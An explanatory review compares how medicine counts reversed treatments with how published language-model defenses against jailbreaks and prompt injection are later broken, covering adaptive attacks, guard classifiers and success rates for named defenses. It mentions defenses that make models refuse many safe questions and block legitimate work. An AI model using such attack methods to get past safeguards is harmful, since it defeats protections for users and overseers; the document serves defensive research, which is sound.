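# How Often Published Defenses for Language Models Are Later Broken or Reversed

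## Defenses, attacks and what counts as a break or a reversal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give harmful help or obey an attacker if the input is worded the right way. A defense is any method meant to stop that. Researchers and companies regularly publish defenses, often with tests in which attacks almost never succeed, and other researchers sometimes later test the same defenses with stronger attacks. For example, the developers of Meta SecAlign reported that attacks succeeded about 2% of the time on a fixed set of test attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested it and eleven other defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks that adapted to each defense. Those attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time.

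Medical researchers have counted how often better trials overturn treatments that doctors had already adopted. Doing the same for language model defenses requires agreeing on terms first, because people say "the defense failed" about quite different events, and the percentages they cite don't always measure the same thing.

### Attacks and defenses

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the user rewords the question until it answers. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak formally. The attacker turns a harmful request P into a different prompt T(P), and the jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's response to T(P) fulfills the intent of P. The judge checks the response against P because T(P) may look nothing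 like what the attacker wants.

Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about its Claude Fable 5 model, describes a minor jailbreak as one that unlocks only requests the developer had blocked out of caution, and a narrow harmful jailbreak as one that unlocks a specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, and developers worry about this kind most.

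A prompt injection is a set of instructions planted in material a model reads, so that the model acts against its own user. For example, an assistant reads someone's email to summarize it, one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant follows it.

Many defenses sit outside the model. A guard classifier is a separate, usually small model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2024) documents one that screens text for prompt injections. Another, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, marks a prompt as malicious if the prompt explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would work, according to its documentation. If an input guard flags a prompt, the user typically gets a canned refusal and the main model never answers.

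Other defenses are part of the model itself. A developer can train the model further on examples of attacks, such as thousands of documents with planted commands, and reward it for sticking to the user's task. Meta SecAlign is a defense of this type. Unlearning is more ambitious: it tries to remove specified knowledge or abilities from a trained model, such as how to grow a dangerous virus, so that a jailbreak can't bring them out. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download them and try to train the removed ability back in. Fine-tuning resistance is a defense's ability to withstand such training.

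Xu and colleagues also list safety instructions that the developer writes into the model's system prompt, and methods that intervene while the model produces its answer. Real products usually combine several of these defenses. Here, "safeguard" means a defense that runs on a deployed model.

### Who the attacker is

Whether a defense works always depends on the attacker. The threat model is the stated set of assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, access, budget and goal. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can calculate how each small change to the input changes the output. An attacker with access to scores can only send inputs, but sees the probabilities that the model or the guard assigns. An attacker with access only to outputs sees what an ordinary chatbot user sees.

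The attacker's computing budget is more contentious. Nasr and colleagues allow a large one, arguing that a defense isn't secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That assumption is right for testing whether a defense is sound. It fits less well when a developer aims only to make attacks expensive, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company does for universal jailbreaks.

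The threat model also determines which later results count against a defense. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who cannot fine-tune the model. If a defense's developers made the same assumption, defeating it by fine-tuning is informative but does not contradict their claims.

Tests also differ in how the attacker behaves. A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks. It takes few resources to run and anyone can repeat it, but a developer may have trained the defense on those attacks or similar ones. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. The attacker tries something, looks at the response, revises the attack and tries again.

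Adaptive attacks do not always succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. For an operator who already used such a filter, this result would be a reaffirmation, meaning that an adopted defense passes a later, stronger test. The task was to keep embedded secrets from leaking, though, and checking for a known secret is much easier for a program than deciding whether a chemistry answer is dangerous.

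### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts or target requests on which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Counting attempts can give a very different rate from counting requests.

Take an invented case. A tester has 100 forbidden requests and tries each one 20 times, which makes 2,000 attempts, and 60 of those attempts work. Per attempt, the ASR is 3%. Per request, if one success in 20 tries is enough to count a request as lost, the answer depends on where the 60 successes fell:

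- If three requests gave way every time and the other 97 never did, the ASR is still 3%.
- If every attempt on every request had the same independent 3% chance, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%.
- If the successes landed on 60 different requests, it is 60%.

With 100 attempts per request instead of 20, the middle figure would be about 95%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the general formula for the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success per attempt. It notes that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, although the attack has not improved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens setting a best-of-392 result beside a single-attempt result to comparing two-year survival in treated patients with three-year survival in untreated ones.

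Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a guide. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, reported by VentureBeat, prompt injections against its model Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded long before the 200th. Presumably some of the test scenarios were much harder than others.

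Adaptive tests usually allow many more tries than static tests. The extra tries account for part of any rise in attack success from static to adaptive tests, though a real attacker gets extra tries too.

Another language model usually judges whether a response counts as harmful. In the experiments behind *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader judged 167 of the 240 to be successful attacks. Treating the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the ASR by 7 to 9 points per defense. Software bugs can also distort ASR. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) reports that correcting errors in existing testing tools raised ASR by up to 28% with no other change. Errors of this size can easily change which of two similar defenses looks better, but they can't explain a move from 2% to 96%.

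### Breaks, reversals and withdrawals

A break is a later test, within the defense's threat model, whose result contradicts its published claim. Meta SecAlign's 96% result counts as a break if the claim was that the model resists prompt injection. The developers' reported 2% on one benchmark is still true, but treating that figure as the whole claim seems too generous, because people install defenses to stop attacks. Whether a break has happened depends on what the developer promised, so a developer who promises little is hard to contradict. In its statement on Fable 5, Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and claims only that testers had not yet found a universal one, so finding a narrow jailbreak doesn't contradict its claim.

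A reversal is a finding that an adopted defense works no better than having no defense or using a simpler one. Unlike a break, a reversal must be shown by running the same attacks on the same model both with the defense and with it turned off or replaced by the simpler one.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show that safety figures are misleading without a comparison to the same model unguarded. A guarded chatbot can refuse because the guard blocked the request or because the model itself declined, and published safety figures add the two together. When harmful requests arrived as images, one system with a text-only guard refused 91 out of 100, but the guard produced none of those refusals. On a second model, which answers such requests readily, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guard and 59% and 61% of the time with two text-only guards. A guard that also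 reads images reduced the rate to 2%. Neither text-only guard accepts images, so these results don't contradict findings about how well it works on text. For an operator who had relied on one to protect an image-reading chatbot, the results would still be a reversal, even though no attack had broken the guard.

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put unsafe questions to six open-weight models, first with no defense and then with each of eleven defenses. On five of the six models, Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the user's request before the model answers, let through more unsafe questions than no defense. The share let through rose from 7.5% to 31.5% on a Llama model and from 28.0% to 31.2% on a Mistral model, though the Mistral increase could be noise.

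The same results are relevant to the "lesser alternative" half of the definition. SmoothLLM runs a model repeatedly on altered copies of the input and was among the methods that needed the most computation in the comparison. On four of the six models, it stopped no more unsafe questions than a simple check for statistically odd text, though that check also refused many harmless requests. But the questions had no attack attached, and SmoothLLM is designed to disrupt engineered attack strings. The comparison therefore suggests a reversal but doesn't establish one, and it doesn't show whether anyone had adopted the defense.

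A withdrawal happens when the adopter takes a defense out of use for any reason, including one unrelated to attacks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that Fable 5 had been silently passing some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Researchers complained, and within days of the release Anthropic said it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible one, although nobody had beaten the hidden one. Meta came closer to reversing its own practice when it dropped a separate "injection" label from the second version of Prompt Guard after finding the objective "too broad to be useful".

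A defense can be both broken and withdrawn without the break causing the withdrawal. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses, including the Protect AI detector, and their attack succeeded against that detector more than 90% of the time. Arcjet's *The best tools to detect and block prompt injection in production*, a competing vendor's page, reports that LLM Guard, the toolkit built to use the detector, was archived on July 9, 2026, about nine months after the re-test. There is no evident link between the two events, and maintainers abandon open-source projects for many reasons.

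In the case of Fable 5, a reported break was linked to the withdrawal of the model, rather than of its safeguards. Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with its safeguards and an improved classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

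A defense can still be worth keeping after someone breaks it. In the Claude Opus 4.6 figures, safeguards cut the share of prompt injections that got through by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those safeguards do not stop a persistent attacker, but switching them off would let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that the detectors they defeated can still block unsophisticated attacks.

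A defense can also make a model refuse too many safe questions. Self-Defend, another of the eleven defenses in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, cut the share of unsafe questions that a Gemma model accepted from 11% to zero, but it made the model refuse more than half of a set of safe questions that contained sensitive words. Many operators would not want such a defense, even if nobody ever broke it.

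As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of reversals among language model defenses using the medical method. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, synthesized 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, but they used structured comparison instead of tallying results, and they computed no pooled effect because the studies measured incompatible things. Xu and colleagues benchmarked 13 attacks against five defenses and did not trace what happened to adopted practices. Nasr and colleagues came closer by re-testing twelve defenses, but they chose those defenses to cover a wide range of techniques and counted breaks rather than reversals.

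## How medicine counts its own reversals

Two American physicians, Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, have counted medical reversals since 2011 with a changing group of co-authors. They take every original article that a leading journal published over several years, pick out those that test something doctors do, and sort them by whether doctors already did it and whether it passed the test. This keeps them from choosing mostly treatments they already dislike. They still depend on which treatments other researchers chose to test, which limits what the percentages mean.

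### Sorting the studies

Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, went through the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 original articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice. The team put 139 of those aside as inconclusive and sorted the rest into four categories:

| | Practice did better than the comparison | Practice did no better |
|---|---|---|
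| New practice | Replacement: 756 | Back to the drawing board: 165 |
| Established practice | Reaffirmation: 138 | Reversal: 146 |

Studies compare a new practice with whatever doctors currently do, and an established practice with something lesser, such as a placebo, an older treatment or nothing.

New practices did far better than established ones. Of the 981 articles on new practices, 77% ended in replacement, while only 38% of the 363 articles on established practices ended in reaffirmation. The gap probably arises because researchers tend to re-test an established practice when somebody has begun to doubt it, and because journal editors prefer studies in which a new treatment works. It is weak evidence that untried treatments are twice as good as the ones in use.

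Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, used a larger sample and a stricter procedure:

1. They chose journals and years: the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017, since the team had already covered its previous decade. This gave 7,036 original articles.
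2. They kept only randomized controlled trials of a medical practice. In such a trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment and which get the comparison, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. That left 3,017.
3. They coded each practice as new or established. A new practice is one that doctors use only inside clinical trials. To call a practice established, the team needed a guideline that recommended it or proof that doctors used it outside trials. They set aside 1,373 trials of new practices.
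4. They coded the result. Researchers normally name a primary outcome before a trial begins, such as deaths within a year. A trial was positive if the practice met that outcome and negative if it didn't. It was inconclusive if the results were mixed, for example if patients survived longer but functioned no better. After the team removed 1,229 positive or inconclusive trials, 415 tentative reversals remained.
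5. They looked for a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on one question. In 19 cases the review contradicted the trial, and the team dropped those. The final count was 396.

Two people coded each article independently, a third settled disagreements, and four physicians checked every reversal on the list. The team also checked the reversals against systematic reviews, which confirmed only 209 of the 396. The reviews were inconclusive for another 109, and the team found no review for the other 78, so nearly half of the reversals rest mainly on a single trial each.

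### Compression stockings after stroke

One reversal on the 2019 list began as a sensible practice. A stroke often leaves people unable to walk, and clots can then form in the deep veins of their legs. A clot that breaks loose and reaches the lungs can kill. Anticoagulant drugs prevent clots but also cause bleeding, which largely cancels the benefit, so most national stroke guidelines recommended tight elastic stockings instead.

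The recommendation had evidence behind it. Dennis, Cranswick and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of thigh-length graduated compression stockings*, describe a review of 17 trials in which stockings cut the odds of a clot by 63%. But 15 of the trials were in surgical patients, and only one was in stroke patients. In that small trial, clots formed in 7 of 65 patients with stockings and 7 of 32 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors also had a plausible explanation for why stockings should work, which was that pressure on the leg narrows the deep veins, speeds up the blood in them and helps the calf muscles to pump.

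Dennis and colleagues then ran a trial with 2,518 immobile stroke patients at 64 hospitals in the UK, Italy and Australia. They assigned 1,256 patients to routine care with thigh-length stockings and 1,262 to routine care alone. Staff took the stockings off before the leg scans so the technicians would not know who had worn them. Within 30 days, 126 patients with stockings (10.0%) and 133 without (10.5%) had a clot in the large veins behind the knee or in the thigh. Skin breaks, ulcers, blisters or dead skin affected 64 patients with stockings (5%) and 16 without (1%). The harm figures are less reliable than the clot figures because the people recording skin problems knew which group each patient was in.

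The null result is unlikely to mean that the trial was too small to detect a worthwhile benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.9 percentage points worse with stockings to 2.9 points better. Before seeing results by group, the trial's steering committee had decided that the smallest worthwhile benefit was 4 points.

It is less clear why stockings fail after a stroke if they work after surgery. One possible reason is that surgical patients put them on before the operation and lie still for hours or days, while stroke patients get them only once they are immobile and may stay that way for weeks. Weak legs might also keep the calf muscles from pumping. But the trial gives neither explanation much support, because the stockings did not work noticeably better in patients who joined the trial early or in those who could still lift both legs.

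In *Thigh-length compression stockings and deep vein thrombosis after stroke*, a commentary published with the trial, Bath and England (2009) considered how the result could be wrong. For example, only 73% of patients wore the stockings as directed for the full 30 days. Bath and England still concluded that doctors should stop using stockings after stroke and that the guidelines had to change. Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence withdrew its provisional recommendation in February 2010, and the Scottish guideline body advised against above-knee stockings that June, according to STARs' *The results of the CLOTS trial changed National Guidelines*, a training page for stroke staff.

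This reversal applies only to stroke patients. Bath and England still accepted that stockings work after surgery. A later trial, *Graduated compression stockings as adjuvant to pharmaco-thromboprophylaxis in elective surgical patients*, casts doubt on that, at least for surgical patients who already get anticlotting drugs.

### What to divide by

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that 396 of the 3,017 trials, or 13%, were reversals. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which can't be reversed because doctors haven't adopted them yet. The other 1,644 tested established practices, and the 396 reversals are 24% of those.

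Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied nearly the same method to three cancer journals from 2009 to 2018. The same division works for all three counts:

| Count | Studies of a practice | Studies of an established practice | Reversals | Share of all | Share of established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
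| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

Reversals make up nearly the same share of everything tested in the 2013 and 2019 counts. As a share of tests of established practices, they fall from 40% to 24%, mostly because the 2019 coders put more than half of their trials in that group, while the 2013 coders put only about a quarter there. The *Lancet* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* may publish more trials of established practices, and the 2019 team may also have used the label more freely. The fall should therefore not be read as a sign that medicine improved.

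Inconclusive studies also affect the rate. In the 2013 count, 79 of the 363 articles on established practices neither reversed nor reaffirmed the practice. Excluding them raises the reversal rate to 146 out of 284, or 51%.

People also quote a figure of 46%. *The reversal of cardiology practices* (Prasad and Cifu, 2013) gives it as the proportion for the 146 reversals among 363 articles, but 146 out of 363 is 40%. The 46% probably comes from the group's earlier single-year count. Ipaktchian (2012), in an interview with the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis, describes that count as 35 trials from 2009, of which a little less than half found no benefit.

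### Why no rate describes medicine as a whole

Prasad and Cifu's counts can't support their further claim that nearly half of medical practices may be in error, because the practices researchers test in trials are not a random sample. For example, nobody runs trials that withhold insulin from people with type 1 diabetes.

Suppose medicine had 1,000 practices and researchers tested only the 100 that looked most doubtful. If 40 of those failed, the reversal rate would be 40%. If 45 of the other 900 were also useless, the true share of useless practices would be 8.5%. The reversal rate could also be too low, if doctors protect their weakest practices from testing. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) cites an analysis of the Cochrane reviews, a large collection of systematic reviews, in which the evidence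 could neither support nor refute 49% of the treatments. Nobody knows how many of those would fail a good trial.

Funding affects which practices get tested. Only 9% of the reversals in the 2019 count came from trials that industry alone had funded, while industry funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials over a roughly similar period. A company has little reason to re-test a product that already sells. Editors' choices about what to print also affect the reversal rate. The failure of a widely used treatment makes a striking article, which would raise the rate, but many negative trials are never published, which would lower it.

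The peer reviewers of the 2019 study, whose comments *eLife* published, also asked whether its definition of a reversal was too permissive, since some of the "established" practices might never have been widely used. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this a fair point. They replied that they had required a guideline or proof of use outside trials, but conceded that actual use might range from occasional to nearly universal. Measuring it would have meant searching administrative databases for every practice. Readers therefore can't use this list to determine how often *widespread* practices fail.

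The reviewers also asked why the team had left out the *BMJ*, a British journal with a record of publishing this kind of result. The team replied that it had agreed on three journals with its funder, and that the work had already taken 7,000 person-hours and hundreds of thousands of dollars. These constraints explain the choice but don't make the sample more representative.

A third objection was that the team had not graded the quality of the trials, so a poorly designed trial could count as much as a good one. The team accepted part of this in the published study. The coders relied on each trial's own authors to judge whether the result was positive, and they did not assess the quality of the systematic reviews they used as a check. But they preferred Cochrane reviews, which are well regarded, and these supplied 147 of the 209 confirmations.

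A related problem is that the coding rule treats a trial as negative if the practice misses its primary outcome, but good treatments sometimes miss. Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting a benefit of a given size, so even if every established practice worked that well, 10% to 20% of re-tests would fail. The stockings trial had a narrow enough confidence interval to rule out such a miss, but some others on the list did not.

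The team's count of 396 refers to trials, so it can include the same practice more than once. Heart bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine appears twice among the 20 examples they print, once for a 2016 trial and once for a 2017 trial. Anyone who copies the method for language model defenses will have to decide early whether to count defenses or papers.

A better design would start from a list of adopted practices and find out what happened to each one. The group has moved toward this design. Cifu's publication list, *Medical Reversal*, includes a 2024 study of reversals among practices that US National Institutes of Health guidelines recommended during the COVID-19 pandemic.

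### Why doctors adopt practices that later fail

Prasad and Cifu blame reversals on weak evidence at the time a treatment is adopted. One of their examples is a group of drugs for irregular heartbeat. After a heart attack, patients with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs reliably suppressed those beats. Cardiologists were so confident in the drugs that many thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo, which made it hard to recruit patients for a trial. When researchers ran one, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. Extra heartbeats were a surrogate outcome, something doctors measure because it is quicker or easier to observe than what patients care about, which in this case was survival.

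Observational studies can mislead because they compare patients whose doctors chose different treatments, and doctors may give one treatment to healthier patients. In the 1990s, such studies linked bypass surgery without a heart-lung machine to better early results, and the operation became popular again. But in a randomized trial of 2,203 patients, those who had it were 28% more likely to die within five years than those who had the standard operation.

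Sometimes doctors had little more than a plausible mechanism and expert agreement to support a treatment. International guidelines gave their highest recommendation to a balloon pump that supports circulation when the heart is failing, although no randomized trial had tested it for that condition. A trial of 600 patients later found no difference in deaths within 30 days.

Doctors wrongly generalized from other patients when they prescribed statins to people on dialysis, as they had with compression stockings. Statins lower cholesterol and clearly help people who have had a heart attack, and doctors widely gave them to dialysis patients, who have high rates of heart disease. In a trial with more than 2,700 dialysis patients, a statin cut "bad" cholesterol by 43% but did not reduce heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

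Even a randomized trial can be too little evidence if it is small. Haslam and colleagues describe olaratumab, a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2016 based on one small trial. Thousands of patients received it before a larger trial found no survival benefit in 2019. The drug isn't among their 64 reversals because the larger trial had not yet appeared as a full journal article.

These cases are persuasive, but they include only practices that failed. Showing that weak evidence leads to reversal would also require checking how many of the practices that passed a later trial began with equally weak evidence. Neither Herrera-Perez and colleagues nor Haslam and colleagues made that comparison.

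Prasad and Cifu also overstate what better evidence would achieve. They argue that if doctors adopted a practice only after one unbiased trial at the usual 5% significance level, only 5% of practices would later be reversed. But 5% is the chance that a useless treatment passes a trial, and the share of useless treatments among those that pass can be much higher. If 100 treatments go to trial, only 10 work, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, then 8 of the 10 will pass, along with 4 or 5 of the 90 that don't work. More than a third of the treatments doctors then adopt will be useless. Requiring a trial still helps a great deal, since doctors might otherwise adopt all 100.

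Reversals also tend to come late. In the cancer count, doctors had used the reversed practices for a median of at least nine years before the trial that reversed them, and had used one for 50 years. A reversal does not always change what doctors do. Prasad and Ioannidis give the example of stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed artery open. In 2007 a large trial found that routine stenting did no better than drugs for patients with stable chest pain. Stenting in the US fell by 13% the following month, but by 2010 it had returned to its earlier level.

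Defenders of a reversed practice often argue that it still helps some subgroup of patients. Prasad and Ioannidis accept that this can happen but think it is more often an excuse. They propose that reviving a practice should require evidence at least as rigorous as the trial that reversed it. That rule seems fair, because the defenders are sometimes right. Haslam and colleagues describe two lung cancer drugs, erlotinib and gefitinib, that regulators approved after a small improvement in survival. Several later trials found no survival benefit. Researchers then discovered that the drugs worked mainly in patients whose tumors had particular mutations.

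## Re-tests of many published defenses at once

Prasad, Cifu and their co-authors counted trials that other researchers had run. In studies of machine learning defenses, by contrast, one team usually picks a group of published defenses, designs attacks against all of them and reports the results together. This lets the team attack every defense with similar skill and effort. But the same people choose the defenses and the attacks, and a study in which every defense held up would probably be harder to publish.

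### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers first re-tested groups of published defenses on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for anyone to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. To make one, the attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, and then changes the pixels in small steps that make a mistake more likely.

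In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. The methods came from the first seven papers to propose any. All ten failed against attacks designed around them. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. One method caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it, but every attack that took it into account succeeded, with alterations only about 10% larger.

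Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, came closer to the medical method by covering a whole conference. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to protect against an attacker with full access to the classifier. They excluded two papers with mathematical proofs and one that claimed protection only against attackers without access. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues worked around the useless gradient and got past six of these defenses completely and one partially.

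The other two defenses used adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. In the better-known version, the developers generate new attacks against the classifier throughout training instead of using a fixed collection. The resulting classifier correctly labeled only 47% of attacked images from a standard set of small photographs. The defense survived in the sense that the new attacks did not contradict its developers' claims. They had also run all the checks that would have exposed a useless gradient.

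The share of developers who tested their defenses against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on every one. They got past all thirteen. Developers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

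Under attack, most of the thirteen defended classifiers did no better than an ordinary one. Many developers had also claimed that their defense worked better when combined with adversarial training, but many of these combinations did worse than adversarial training alone. Those results would count as reversals if anyone had adopted the defenses. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers before submitting the paper. One team did not respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

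Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses and each attack needed careful tuning.

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot these lessons when they turned to language models. Most developers tested their defenses on fixed collections of old attacks, or with a generic automated attack that used little compute.

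### Eight defenses for tool-using agents

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests eight defenses for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or payment systems. It describes the eight as a representative and practical subset of earlier proposals. Three look for injected instructions in the material the agent reads, four change the agent's input (for example, by repeating the user's request at the end), and one trains the model to ignore injections.

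Zhan and colleagues used 100 test cases and two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Ordinary injections against the Vicuna agent succeeded 56% of the time with no defense and 12% of the time against the trained model. Against the Llama agent, they succeeded 9% of the time with no defense. After the researchers optimized the injected text against each defense, attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time for every combination of agent and defense they tested. They skipped two of the defenses on the Llama agent because its input format already separated tool output from the rest of the conversation.

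One of the eight was the Protect AI detector that Nasr and colleagues also re-tested. It flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the optimized ones on one agent and 10% on the other. Because both studies tested this detector, adding their results together would count it as broken twice.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against defended agents than ordinary injections did against undefended ones. This comparison can't show whether the defenses made the agents less safe, because the undefended agents never faced the optimized attacks. The attacker had the weights of both the model and the defense, which is realistic for open-weight models but not for most commercial products. Since both models were small and already old, the results are better evidence about the defenses' original tests than about the risk to a current agent.

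### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They chose twelve defenses to cover four approaches: adding protective text to the prompt, training the model on attacks, filtering with a separate detector, and adding a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

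Nasr and colleagues ran the same loop of proposing, scoring and revising attacks in four ways:

- **Gradients.** An algorithm uses the model's weights to decide which words to change. They found this unreliable for text and used it against only one defense.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes attacks, and training rewards it for the ones that score best. The attacking model had no safety training, so it did not refuse the work.
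- **Search.** A language model rewrites the best attempts so far, using up to 800 queries to the defended system for each scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successes by hand. The search attack often used little of its large computing budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, and counting only scenarios where the search succeeded, it took a median of 14 queries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard.

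Most of the defenses' developers originally reported attack success rates near zero. The table below gives success rates for a static attack and the adaptive attacks. Unless noted otherwise, the model is Gemini 2.5 Pro and the static attack is the standard one in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as managing email and booking travel. A dash marks defenses that the team tested on other benchmarks.

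| Defense | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% |
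| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | – | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injections | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden task | Almost no missed attacks (developers' claim) | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
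| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The search also broke MELON more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. On a Llama model, it succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Publishing a paper about a defense can give attackers this knowledge, which weakens any defense that relies on secrecy.

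The study is often summarized as showing that attack success rose from near zero to above 90%, which fits the developers' original tests better than it fits the table. On Gemini, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so even a static test showed almost no benefit. Nasr and colleagues mention a static rate as low as 1% for Spotlighting, but the agent in that test used Meta SecAlign, a model that resisted the static attack 95% of the time without any added defense. GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time with no added defense, so any defense would have looked perfect on it in a static test, yet the search attack succeeded against the model in 75% of scenarios.

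The study also supplies the with-and-without comparison that a reversal requires. The results are mixed:

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% |

PromptGuard made little or no difference on either model. PIGuard helped on both, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. That is hard to reconcile with Spotlighting's result on GPT-5 Mini, where attack success fell by 28 points. The drop may be partly luck, since they also say that the search varies a lot between runs. They expect that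 a search with a larger budget would beat GPT-5 Mini too.

The search attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt. Anyone can get that score from an open detector by running a copy, but a company with a private detector doesn't have to reveal it. So for a private detector, the table's figures are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

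#### People against automated search

The search attack and the competition overlapped on 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans because it treats all the participants as a single attacker and gives the search only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. So in 2025 the search was already about as good as a strong individual.

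The competition also ran each scenario with and without a defense. With MELON, the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Each comparison used a single scenario, and participants chose where to spend their effort, so the increase doesn't show that PromptGuard helps attackers.

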